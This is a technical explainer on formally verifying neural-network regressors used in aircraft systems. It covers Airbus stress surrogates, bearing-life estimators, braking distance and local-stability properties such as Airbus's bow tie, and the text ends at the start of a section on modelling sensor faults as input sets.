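# Formal verification of neural network regressors in aviation under large input perturbations

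## Neural networks that predict quantities in aircraft systems

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it does not. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* that most published work of this kind concerns classifiers, which assign a label to an input. Aircraft manufacturers also want to use regressors, which output one or more numbers. Small measurement errors constantly disturb a regressor's inputs. Safety engineers also have to consider large perturbations, which are input changes well beyond measurement noise, such as several readings that are tens of per cent off or a sensor that has stopped working.

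Many of these regressors are surrogate models, fast models trained to imitate a slow engineering simulation. They are used because the reference models that engineers have already qualified tend to need too much memory and computing time to run on board, as Ducoffe (2022) explains for Airbus in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*.

### Three uses

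The first use is predicting stress from loads. Maintenance programmes for aircraft structures often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have similar flight histories, and they plan for the worst case. Airbus is developing networks that convert the external loads on an individual aircraft into the stresses in its parts, so that operators can base maintenance on that aircraft's own history. Predicting too little stress understates a part's fatigue, so the part may stay in service too long, while predicting too much means the operator pays for unnecessary maintenance.

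Remaining useful life (RUL) is the estimated operating time left before a component must be replaced. The equipment maker Collins Aerospace built a neural network that estimates the RUL of mechanical bearings, and offered it as a test problem for a verification competition. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the network's output as an aid to maintenance on the ground. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces Collins's account, in which an RUL function typically takes sensor readings from several successive time steps as input, and a later version could inform pilots in flight. Overestimating RUL is the dangerous error, because a worn bearing then stays in service.

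Braking distance is the third case. A system that warns the crew of a runway overrun must quickly estimate the distance the aircraft will take to stop under the current landing conditions. An estimate that is too short can lead to the aircraft running off the end of the runway. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, call such underestimation potentially deadly and expect certification authorities to reject it. An estimate that is too long may cause a needless go-around or diversion.

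### The network as a formula

The networks in these studies are mostly plain feed-forward ones: numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other, with no loops. For a network with k layers and an input vector x, the calculation is as follows, in a form close to that of Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*:

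- x₀ = x
- zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and xᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0), for each hidden layer i = 1, …, k−1
- f(x) = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Wᵢ is a table of weights with one row per neuron. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds its own bias, a constant from the list bᵢ. The function max(z, 0), called the ReLU, then replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU, so the prediction can take any value. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the examples. A verifier works on the network after training, when these values are fixed.

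The Airbus stress network predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads. It has two hidden layers of 165 neurons each and a total of 76,641 weights and biases, which is tiny compared with image recognition networks. The Collins network is convolutional, so it slides one small group of weights along its input instead of giving each connection its own weight. A convolution is still a weighted sum plus a bias, so the formula covers it too.

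The ReLUs let the network apply different weighted sums to different inputs, depending on which neurons output zero. Without them, it would apply the same weighted sum to every input. For example, the two-neuron network f(x) = 1 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, then falls in a straight line.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network f, an input set X and a required output region Y. The goal is to determine whether the property holds, meaning that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the tent network, let X be all numbers from −1 to 1 and let Y be all numbers up to 0.5. The property fails because f(0) = 1. An input in X that breaks the property, such as x = 0, is called a counterexample. If X runs only from 0.6 to 1, the output never exceeds 0.4, so the property holds.

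For a regressor with several outputs, the required region is usually a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ on each output j. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, folds all the limits into one number, which in simplified notation is

g(x) = maxⱼ max( fⱼ(x) − uⱼ, lⱼ − fⱼ(x) ).

The function g is positive whenever any output leaves its limits. The property therefore holds exactly when the maximum of g over the whole input set is zero or less, so verifying the property means searching for that maximum.

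A verification tool can return three answers: proved, refuted or unknown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how the field's annual contest judges these answers. Each problem has a time limit and a specification file that describes what counts as a counterexample. If the tool shows that no input fits that description, it has proved the property. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the reported input, but a claim of proof is much harder to check. When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore accept the reported violation if its counterexample works. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

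That penalty concerns soundness. A sound method never declares a false property proved. A complete method, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Incomplete methods are usually faster. They calculate limits that certainly contain the network's outputs but may be wider than necessary. If these limits fit inside Y, the property is proved; if they do not, the network may be at fault or the calculation may simply have been too coarse, and the method has to answer "unknown". (The Airbus paper by Ducoffe and colleagues uses the two terms in this way when it explains its own method, but its survey of earlier work has them the wrong way round.)

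Completeness has limits in practice. Kouvaros and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Even a complete tool will therefore sometimes answer "unknown" if it has a time limit. Completeness can also depend on the type of network. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claim it only for ReLU networks. Rounding can undermine soundness, because an argument that is valid for exact numbers can fail when a computer rounds its arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding, but not every tool does.

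### Where the input set comes from

In aviation, the inputs that matter follow from the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which engineers design the model. Developers of self-driving cars build the ODD out of driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, argue for defining it in aviation by parameters and data. In the easiest case, which Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls a "simple" ODD, the model has a small number of sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. The ODD is then a box with one dimension per input.

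EASA has made the ODD central to learning assurance, its name for the planned activities that justify confidence in a trained model. It has given developers little help in writing one down, so Werner (2026) proposes a tabular format in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Regulators still ask in their initial guidance for evidence that a model is stable and robust across the entire ODD, including edge cases, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

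Cofer, who works at Collins, sorts failures by where they occur in the operational design domain (ODD). Generalization concerns new inputs inside the ODD that fall between the training examples. Stability concerns small disturbances around those examples. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary, and he compares it to the abnormal-input tests that conventional avionics software must already pass. Large perturbations are mostly a robustness problem, since a big enough change to an ordinary input will move it to or beyond the edge of the ODD.

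A single query over the whole ODD would be ideal, but it is usually too hard for networks of industrial size. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) instead uses many smaller queries, each covering a set of disturbed inputs around one point of the test data. The Airbus team does the same. The resulting proofs hold only inside those sets, so the space between them remains unverified.

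### Why a regressor has no built-in pass line

If the correct class of an image is c, a classifier's output for c must stay larger than every other output throughout the input set. The engineer has to choose how much disturbance to allow in the input, but not how much change in the answer is acceptable, because any change of label is a failure.

A regressor's output changes with almost any change in input, and it should, because a heavier load produces a higher stress. The property to be verified therefore needs a tolerance, which someone has to choose, and the verdict depends on that choice. If the tolerance is too tight, every useful network fails, and if it is too loose, a bad network can pass with a valid proof that is worth very little. In the Airbus study, the tolerance reflects safety requirements from the structure experts who work on the maintenance product. A reader who doubts their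 figures has grounds to doubt the value of the proofs, however good the verifier is.

Sometimes a later decision determines which outputs are acceptable. Kouvaros and colleagues verified a Boeing network that estimates the probability of a collision on landing. The surrounding system rejects the landing when this probability exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.75, so the property only has to require that the output stay on the correct side of 0.75. Stress and RUL estimates generally feed into fatigue calculations and maintenance schedules, where a 3 per cent error shifts the result slightly and a 30 per cent error shifts it a lot, with no obvious point in between at which the prediction becomes unsafe.

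The tolerance can differ for overestimates and underestimates. For braking distance, Ducoffe's 2022 slides equate safety with never predicting a shorter distance than the reference model. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of safety. A network that Airbus trained to minimise squared error had good accuracy but still underestimated the distance in about 55 per cent of test cases.

### Why sampling cannot settle the question

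An alternative to a proof is to check the network's predictions on many perturbed inputs. Airbus used to do this for its stress networks, taking random samples around each test point. Ducoffe and colleagues describe the practice as partial and computationally demanding.

Suppose each of the 216 loads can vary between a low and a high value. The input set is then a 216-dimensional box with 2²¹⁶ corners, or about 10⁶⁵. A computer making a billion predictions per second would need roughly 3 × 10⁴⁸ years to test them all.

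Random samples do not come close to the extremes of a model's output, which is the more serious problem because the results look reassuring. For example, a model that adds up 216 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has a maximum output of 216. But high and low inputs largely cancel out in nearly every uniform random sample, so the sums have a standard deviation of only about 8.5. The highest of a million samples will typically be around 41, less than a fifth of the true maximum.

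A linear model does not need sampling, because the signs of its weights identify the worst corner of the input range. With ReLUs, the worst point may not be at a corner. For example, the tent network outputs 0 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 and 1 in the middle, so testing every corner would miss the worst point. Searches that follow the network's gradient find bad inputs far more efficiently than random sampling, which makes them a good way to refute a property. However, the property may still be false when these searches find no bad input, just as Dijkstra observed that software testing can reveal bugs but never their absence.

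Samples can support a guarantee if something is known about how the function behaves between them. Gauffriau and colleagues assume that the reference function never decreases when an input increases. Its value at the upper corner of a small cell is therefore an upper bound for the whole cell, and a finite grid of cells covers the domain. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten steps per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and 216 inputs need 10²¹⁶. Dense coverage is realistic for models with few inputs, and Cofer lists it among the tools for low-complexity systems.

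Statistical methods can give a weaker guarantee for inputs of any dimension. In the braking-distance work, Ducoffe shifted the network's predictions upwards and used 181,000 calibration samples to bound the probability of an underestimate at 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion risk that the sample was misleading. The bound requires no assumption about the shape of the network, but it does require future landings to follow the same distribution as the samples. If a combination of sensor faults occurs in one landing in a million, the network could underestimate the distance every time and the bound would still hold.

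## How local stability is stated for a regression model

A regressor is locally stable around an input if its prediction stays within a stated tolerance of the original for every disturbed version of that input in a stated set. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025) calls this property "worst case variation" and lists it alongside overestimation (whether a prediction errs high or low) and monotonicity (the direction in which a prediction moves). The definition does not specify how to measure the disturbance or the tolerance.

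### Absolute and relative limits

The simplest form sets a fixed amount on each side. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, used it for a network that finds the centre of a track in camera images from a small robot car. For a reference input x₀, they require that

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖∞ ≤ δ.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any one component. Local stability requires that no output change by more than δ when each input changes by up to ε, independently of the others.

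The notation and name for this condition vary between sources. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, write almost the same condition with δ for the input and ε for the output, so anyone comparing figures from the two papers has to swap the symbols. Both papers call the condition robustness, and *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) treats "local robustness" and "stability" as synonyms. The toolbox documentation in MathWorks' *Verification* defines a robust network as one whose predicted class does not change, a definition that does not apply to regressors.

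*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives a definition for both classifiers and regressors, in which the output has to stay "consistent", meaning either the same class or a bounded deviation. The paper also fixes the tolerance and searches for the largest ε at which the property still holds, called the local robustness radius. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius refutes every larger one, so a series of queries can narrow down the answer. The radius is often more useful to an engineer than a pass or fail result at a single ε, because it distinguishes a network that holds up to 4.8 per cent but fails at 5 per cent from one that fails at 0.1 per cent.

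Fixed amounts work badly when the inputs have very different sizes, because a change that is negligible for one load may be enormous for another. The relative form scales each limit to the value it applies to:

|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ p_in·|xᵢ| for every input i implies |fⱼ(x′) − fⱼ(x)| ≤ p_out·|fⱼ(x)| for every output j.

Pal and colleagues also express sensor noise as a percentage of the actual reading, which gives odd results near zero. An input of exactly zero cannot change at all, so the input set excludes the case where a sensor wrongly reports a small load when there is none. On the output side, a 5 per cent tolerance allows a predicted stress of 0.01 to change by only 0.0005, which is too small a difference to matter to a maintenance engineer.

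The size of a percentage perturbation also depends on how the values are scaled. Networks usually work on normalised values, as the Airbus stress network does. If normalising only divides each load by a constant, 5 per cent of the normalised value is still 5 per cent of the load. If it also subtracts an average, the two percentages differ. For example, if a load averages 900 units with a standard deviation of 100, a load of 1,000 becomes 1.0. Five per cent of that is 0.05, or 5 units, which is only half a per cent of the real load. A load of exactly 900 becomes zero, so a percentage perturbation doesn't change it at all. A structures engineer can judge a property stated on normalised values only after it has been converted back into physical units.

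### Airbus's bow tie

A relative tolerance is too strict for small stresses, and a fixed one that suits small stresses may be too strict for large ones. Ducoffe and colleagues combine the two. Each of the 216 inputs may move by up to 5 per cent of its value, and the limit on each output i depends on the original prediction:

- |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1, if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10
- |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)|, if |fᵢ(x)| > 10

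They call this property the bow tie, after its shape on a graph. The knot is the range from −10 to 10, which they describe as the small-loads regime, and the wings are everything outside it. The outputs are normalised too, so the 10 is not a stress in engineering units.

| Original prediction | Permitted change | Permitted range | Change as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±1 | 3 to 5 | 25% |
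| 9.9 | ±1 | 8.9 to 10.9 | 10.1% |
| 10.1 | ±0.505 | 9.595 to 10.605 | 5% |
| 40 | ±2 | 38 to 42 | 5% |

The tolerance drops from 1 to about 0.5 as the prediction passes 10, and returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. The verifier can handle this drop because the original prediction is known before the search starts and the limits stay constant throughout a query. However, some verdicts are hard to defend. A prediction that rises from 9.9 to 10.8 passes, but one that falls from 10.8 to 9.9 fails, since the tolerance at 10.8 is only 0.54. Ducoffe and colleagues give no reason for the drop. Setting the tolerance to the larger of 1 and 5 per cent of the prediction would remove it by moving the edge of the knot to 20. Keeping the edge at 10 and cutting the knot's tolerance to 0.5 would also remove it, but would make the test stricter for small stresses.

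The same values apply to all 81 outputs, although stresses in different places could well need different margins. Ducoffe and colleagues made the values adjustable in their software so that structure experts can refine them.

### Turning 81 outputs into one test

For each output j, the bow tie sets the upper limit uⱼ to the original prediction plus that output's tolerance, and the lower limit lⱼ to the prediction minus the tolerance. The 81 outputs therefore have 162 limits. The violation function g described earlier reduces these to one number, the largest amount by which any output goes beyond a limit. That number must not exceed zero anywhere in the input set.

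Suppose a network originally predicts 4, 12 and 40 for its three outputs, and the bow tie limits them to 3–5, 11.4–12.6 and 38–42. A disturbed input then produces 4.7, 12.9 and 39. The first output is 0.3 inside its nearer limit and the third is 1 inside, but the second is 0.3 above its upper limit. So g is 0.3 and the input is a counterexample. Dividing each excess by that output's tolerance would make the sizes easier to compare (12.9 exceeds its limit by half its tolerance). The input would still be a counterexample, because the sign of g would stay the same.

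Taking the maximum makes the test strict when there are many outputs. If each of 81 outputs had a 1 per cent chance of failing at a given test point, and the failures were independent, about 56 per cent of points would fail. The outputs of a real network share neurons, so their failures tend to coincide and fewer points would fail. Even so, a few fragile outputs can cause most of the failures. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest that if certain outputs are repeatedly vulnerable, the designers might reconsider whether those outputs are needed.

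The exact stage of the verification gives an optimisation solver the negation of the property. Each output has two yes/no variables, one per limit. Setting a variable to "yes" forces the prediction to reach or pass that limit, and a final constraint requires at least one "yes". If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values contain a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds for all 81 outputs.

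Pal and colleagues offer two scores for predictions over time. The strict score is the share of time steps at which the calculated output range lies wholly inside the permitted range. The softer score gives partial credit for overlap. If the permitted range is 95 to 105 and the calculated range is 97 to 107, then 8 of the 10 units overlap and the time step scores 80 per cent. Pal and colleagues recommend the strict score for applications that need caution, which surely include most of aviation. An 80 per cent overlap does not mean that 80 per cent of disturbed inputs give acceptable predictions, because the outputs may bunch at one end of the range. Calculating the range too coarsely can also lower an acceptable network's score.

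### Using tools built for classifiers

Many tools for testing and verifying networks expect class scores. Ducoffe gets round this in her 2024 slides by inventing three classes for an output y with limits y_min and y_max:

- s₀ = min(y − y_min, y_max − y), for "within limits"
- s₁ = y_min − y, for "too low"
- s₂ = y − y_max, for "too high"

When y is strictly inside its limits, s₀ is positive and the other scores are negative, so the predicted class is "within limits". For the prediction of 12.9 above, the scores are −0.3, −1.5 and 0.3, so the predicted class is "too high". Local stability now means that the predicted class must not change, so Airbus can use counterexample searches designed for class scores. One extra ReLU is enough to calculate the minimum that the conversion needs, because the minimum of a and b equals a − max(a − b, 0).

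The reverse conversion is just as easy, and verifiers routinely use it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of verification for deployed networks, adds a final layer that subtracts every other class's score from the score of the correct class. Proving that a classifier is locally stable then means proving that these differences stay positive. A regressor needs only a different final layer, which outputs uⱼ − fⱼ(x) and fⱼ(x) − lⱼ for every output j, and these values must not fall below zero.

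In practice, the software has been a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Bukhari and colleagues tried to verify their track-finding network with alpha-beta-CROWN, which had won the recent verification competitions, but found it unsuitable for regression "without modification". They do not say what modification it needed. They then tried four other verifiers through a common interface. Two rejected the network because of unsupported operations, one stopped with an unexplained error, and one returned "unknown".

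Another tool did calculate output limits, but they were nearly useless. With a disturbance of 0.001 to the normalised pixels, it could only place the horizontal position of the track centre between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. At 0.01, the range covered the whole image. Some of this trouble comes from the network's max-pooling and tanh layers rather than from regression. Many verifiers handle these layers badly or not at all, and Bukhari and colleagues blame them for the two rejections. Plain ReLU networks, such as the one at Airbus, avoid that problem.

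The complaint about alpha-beta-CROWN also looks dated. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general engine for bounding numerical functions. Its standard problem is to prove F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F can combine a network with ordinary arithmetic. A user can ask for certified bounds on an output, or write inequalities on outputs in Python and receive "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The bow tie fits this format with one F for each of its 162 limits, except in the trivial case where a prediction lands exactly on a limit.

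Standard formats could already express regression properties before this. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) formalised stability and monotonicity for the Collins RUL estimator and published example properties in the verification competition's specification language. MathWorks documents a function that calculates output limits and demonstrates it on an image regression network, but the user has to compare those limits with a tolerance. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical, such as unsupported layers and a shortage of worked examples, since the tools' examples are mostly of classifiers. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, which also studied a regression network, found that its problem differed substantially from the competition benchmarks and reported shortcomings in the tools.

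### Stability is not correctness

Local stability compares the model with itself. Correctness compares it with the truth, or with the reference simulation that stands in for the truth. If s(x) is the true stress under loads x, correctness within a tolerance τ means

|f(x′) − s(x′)| ≤ τ for every x′ in the input set.

A stable network can still be inaccurate. A network that predicts 25 for every input satisfies every stability property, for disturbances of any size, but it is useless. This matters in practice because developers can train a network to be stable. Ducoffe marks "stable but not accurate" as one of the outcomes on a chart of training results. One training method in her slides gives disturbed inputs the same correct answer as the original input, which trains the network to predict the same stress with or without the disturbance. Too much of this training would push a network towards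 predicting the same value for every input.

A stability proof can still contribute to an argument for correctness. For any disturbed input x′,

|f(x′) − s(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − s(x)| + |s(x) − s(x′)|.

The verifier bounds |f(x′) − f(x)|, and ordinary testing measures |f(x) − s(x)| at the original point. If the verifier proves a tolerance of 1, the test error is 0.4, and the true stress s varies by at most 2 across the input set, then the prediction is off by at most 3.4 anywhere in that set. The bound of 2 has to come from knowledge of the structure, because it does not depend on the network.

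In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes proving correctness directly by dividing the input space into regions and verifying that the network's error stays below a tolerance τ at every point in each region. This requires some knowledge of the true values between the data points. If the true value lies between a and b throughout a region, it is enough to prove that the prediction stays between b − τ and a + τ. For example, with a true value between 18 and 21 and a tolerance of 2, the prediction has to stay between 19 and 20. If the true value varied by more than 4 in that region, no prediction could be shown to satisfy the condition everywhere, and the region would need to be divided again. Collins proposes the method for inputs with few dimensions. With 216 loads, there would be too many regions to verify, so stability around individual test points is a more realistic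 target.

### Checking the tolerance against the physics

Ducoffe and colleagues justify local stability on physical grounds, since nearly equal loads should cause nearly equal stresses. That is reasonable, but it does not imply that a 5 per cent change in the loads changes the stress by at most 5 per cent. The calculations below use invented numbers, not Airbus data.

Suppose two loads act on a part in opposite directions, contributing 100 and −80 to its stress, for a total of 20. If each load can change independently by 5 per cent, the true stress ranges from 95 − 84 = 11 to 105 − 76 = 29, a change of up to 9 either way. At a prediction of 20, the bow tie allows a change of only 1, so even a network that reproduced the physics perfectly would fail.

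The same problem can arise for any stress that is a plain sum of contributions cᵢ. Independent changes of 5 per cent can move the total by as much as 0.05·Σ|cᵢ|, while the wings of the bow tie allow only 0.05·|Σcᵢ|. The first amount is larger whenever any two contributions have opposite signs, and otherwise the two are equal. A perfect model of such a stress therefore fails wherever the stress exceeds 10 and any two loads pull in opposite directions. The limit is looser in the knot. For example, if the contributions are 11 and −7, the stress is 4, the largest change is 0.9, and the model passes. Cancelling loads may partly explain why Airbus found counterexamples mostly where predictions exceeded 10, though the study does not test this.

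Whether the failure matters depends on what the disturbance represents. If the loads have changed, the true stress is now 29 and the network should predict that. If the loads are unchanged and the sensors have misread them, the true stress is still 20 and a prediction of 29 is a serious error. But a network can avoid that error only by being less sensitive to its inputs than the stress is to the loads, which would make it wrong whenever the loads did change. More accurate sensors would help, as would a narrower input set if opposed loads rise and fall together. When both grow by 5 per cent, the stress becomes 105 − 84 = 21, exactly at the limit.

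A violation may therefore be due to a flawed requirement rather than a flawed network. Running the reference simulation on both the original input and the counterexample would help to show which. If the simulated stress also changes by more than the tolerance, no accurate network could have met the requirement. If the simulated stress barely changes, the change predicted by the network is an error. This check takes only two slow simulations per counterexample.

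Tolerances also have to suit the calculation that uses the prediction. Suppose the fatigue life of a part is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the stress (the exponent varies with the material). A stress 5 per cent higher then shortens the life by about 22 per cent (1.05⁻⁵ ≈ 0.78). A prediction 5 per cent below the true stress makes the estimated life about 29 per cent too long, which is the dangerous kind of error. Keeping the error in life to about 5 per cent would require a stress tolerance of about 1 per cent.

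The same rule gives some support to the knot. A change from 4 to 5 is large in relative terms and roughly triples the damage from each load cycle, but a cycle at 5 does only about 1/33,000 as much damage as a cycle at 40. Errors in small stresses hardly affect the total unless small cycles vastly outnumber large ones. (This assumes that the normalised outputs are proportional to the real stresses.)

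Adjusting the tolerance cannot solve both problems, because the opposed loads are a reason to loosen it and the fatigue life is a reason to tighten it. Loosening it to 9 at a stress of 20 would let the perfect model pass, but would also accept life estimates from about a sixth of the original value to 20 times it. Ducoffe and colleagues noted in the January 2024 version of their paper that the requirement was not final and that they had chosen it conservatively. The later version concludes that looser constraints are worth investigating.

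### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant is a bound on how much the output changes per unit of input change. A function with one output has the constant L if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖∞ for all x and x′.

If no input changes by more than ε, the output cannot change by more than Lε. Proving that L is at most δ/ε therefore proves the absolute form of local stability around every input point.

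For the opposed loads, the stress is x₁ − x₂ and L is 2, because a rise in one load and a fall in the other push the stress the same way. A movement of 5 in each load gives a bound of 10 on the change in stress. The true maximum is 9, because the smaller load can move by only 4. For this bound to prove that the stress changes by at most 1, L would have to be 0.2, a tenth of its physical value.

A ReLU network behaves as a weighted sum within each region where no neuron switches between zero and non-zero output. Its smallest valid L is the largest total of absolute weights in any of these regions. Checking every region is rarely feasible, but an upper bound is easy to compute. It is the product, across layers, of the largest total of absolute weights in any row of each layer's weight matrix. This bound is valid because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, but it can be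 loose. In the tent network f(x) = 1 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), the largest row total is 1 in the hidden layer and 2 in the output layer, so the bound is 2, although the slope is never steeper than 1. The bound is too large because it allows for both neurons' outputs rising together, which cannot happen in this network. Such overestimates can multiply across layers, so the product can easily be too large to prove that a stable network is stable.

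Developers can also limit L during training by constraining the weights, which Ducoffe's 2024 slides present as a way to make a network more stable. If the limit is below the slope of the real physics, the model cannot be accurate, for the same reason that a perfect model fails the bow tie when loads oppose each other.

A Lipschitz bound covers the space between test points, which local queries leave unverified. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) aims for the same kind of coverage with a property called global robustness. This property uses a pair (ε, δ), as in the absolute form, but relates separate runs of the network to each other rather than to one fixed reference input. Such coverage requires a single limit that holds for the whole model. If the stress changes by up to 2 units per unit of load in one part of the operating range and by only 0.1 in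 another, a single L must be at least 2, which is 20 times looser than the second part needs. A local query can use the tighter limit there.

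## How abnormal loads and sensor failures become sets of inputs

The Airbus bow tie lets every load vary by up to 5 per cent of its value. This range reasonably describes slightly inaccurate measurements, but a hard landing can change a load by far more, and a broken sensor can report a value unrelated to the load. Both produce adverse inputs, meaning inputs that events or faults have made abnormal, intentionally or not. A verifier can check the network on these inputs only after an engineer has described them as sets.

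### Stability and robustness in aviation guidance

European guidance separates small disturbances from abnormal ones. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its ODD under the fluctuations they expect in service, such as sensor noise. EASA defines stability in the absolute form given earlier, but only for "small perturbations", and gives no figure for "small".

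Robustness in adverse conditions is a separate objective. EASA defines robustness in general as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions", and its adverse conditions are:

- singular points, where a function stops being smooth
- edge cases, in which one ODD parameter takes a rare value, and corner cases, in which at least two do
- out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different distribution than the training data
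- adversarial cases, which do not follow from the requirements but may upset the model's expected behaviour

A ReLU network can have a kink wherever a neuron's input passes through zero, so it has many singular points. The tent network has its maximum at one of these points. Edge and corner cases are rare, but not necessarily extreme. If a parameter is nearly always either high or low, its edge cases lie in the middle of its range. Cofer describes robustness as behaviour near the boundary of the ODD, which would miss those cases.

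The list does not name sensor failure. A dead sensor that reports zero will usually count as out-of-distribution, because the training data are unlikely to include flights in which one reading is zero and all the others look like normal cruise. A frozen sensor is harder to classify, since the value it repeats was correct a moment ago. EASA uses the term "inlier" for a similar error in training data, a wrong value that a range check will not find because it still falls inside the ODD. An example is a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

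Cofer compares robustness to the abnormal-input tests in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. These tests give a program invalid values or corrupted data and check that it responds as its requirements specify, for example by marking a reading as invalid. The comparison is limited because conventional code can have a branch for invalid data, but a plain feed-forward network has no such branch and will calculate a stress from any 216 numbers.

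The vocabulary varies here too. MathWorks' collision-avoidance example, *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, uses "local stability" to mean that two outputs are close to each other and "local robustness" to mean that an output is close to the true answer at the original input. EASA's wording may also change, because the concept paper is early guidance and EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

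### Why one proof covers faults and attackers

If the condition "f(x) lies in Y for every x in X" holds, it covers every input in X regardless of its cause, whether ice, a loose connector or sabotage.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this idea to classifiers. They calculated the largest disturbance a network tolerates, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all its inputs. The bound holds for both random and malicious disturbances. They describe the bound as an interface between the sensors and the network. If the sensor designers commit to keeping errors below it and the network's designers commit to delivering acceptable outputs within it, the two teams can work separately. EASA's concept paper also suggests that an optimisation solver could mimic an adversary searching for an input that defeats the model, which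 is the same search for the maximum of g that verifies a regressor against faults.

An attacker who controls the readings can reproduce the exact counterexample that the solver found, but a counterexample in which 216 readings each shift by a precise amount may never arise from a fault in the life of a fleet. Engineers who are concerned only with faults can ask whether any physical cause would produce the counterexample and, if none would, verify a narrower set. The proof protects against an attacker only if the altered inputs stay inside X. If X allows for two corrupted channels, the proof does not cover an attacker who can corrupt three.

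### Real combinations from air-data sensors

Airbus and TU Delft are studying combined faults in air data sensors for EASA in a project called NADIR. Air data are the measurements used to calculate an aircraft's airspeed, altitude and angle to the airflow. According to EASA's project page, several recent safety events showed that a single cause can corrupt two or more of these parameters consistently, so the wrong values pass the cross-checks and reach the flight control laws. NADIR evaluates fault detectors, not neural regressors, but a regressor that uses air data would receive the same faulty readings.

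Goupil's work for Airbus, *Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems* (2026), covers sensors that measure angle of attack, total pressure, static pressure and altitude. Contaminated probes, severe fuselage damage and damage during maintenance can make several of them wrong at once. *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* (Porcescu, 2026) adds icing, volcanic ash, bird strikes, insect nests, blocked drains and manufacturing defects to these causes. It also tests a detection method on fault scenarios defined by Airbus, which include simultaneous blockages, frozen signals and biases. Commercial aircraft typically compare redundant sensors and use the median, so with three sensors, two identical wrong readings make the median wrong.

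A completely blocked Pitot tube, for example, makes the airspeed reading increasingly too high during a climb, as Airbus' *The Adverse Effects of Unrealistic Simulator Scenarios* explains. The tube measures total pressure, and the aircraft calculates airspeed from the difference between total and static pressure. As the aircraft climbs, static pressure falls while the pressure trapped in the tube stays constant, so the difference grows.

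Suppose the blockage occurs at 5,000 feet and the aircraft keeps climbing at a correct airspeed reading of 250 knots. In a standard atmosphere, the faulty reading will be about 283 knots at 6,000 feet and 312 knots at 7,000 feet. At 7,000 feet, the trapped pressure is only 7 per cent above the correct total pressure, but the airspeed reading is 25 per cent too high. An engineer who sizes an input set therefore has to know whether the network receives pressure or airspeed. A single sensor can also feed several inputs, so an error in static pressure, for example, affects both airspeed and altitude.

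It is not clear how often such errors agree closely enough to go unnoticed. Airbus tells instructors not to simulate two tubes blocked at the same time, which it considers unrealistic, although it notes that the result would be "erroneous but consistent" airspeed. One cause can affect every channel, however. In one incident, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that blocked drain holes had caused wrong airspeeds in all three systems at various times during take-off and climb, but the aircraft's systems detected the errors and disconnected the autopilot and autothrust.

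### From a fault to an input set

Let xᵢ be the correct reading on channel i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the lowest and highest values the channel can report. The common faults produce the following sets, cut off at aᵢ and bᵢ.

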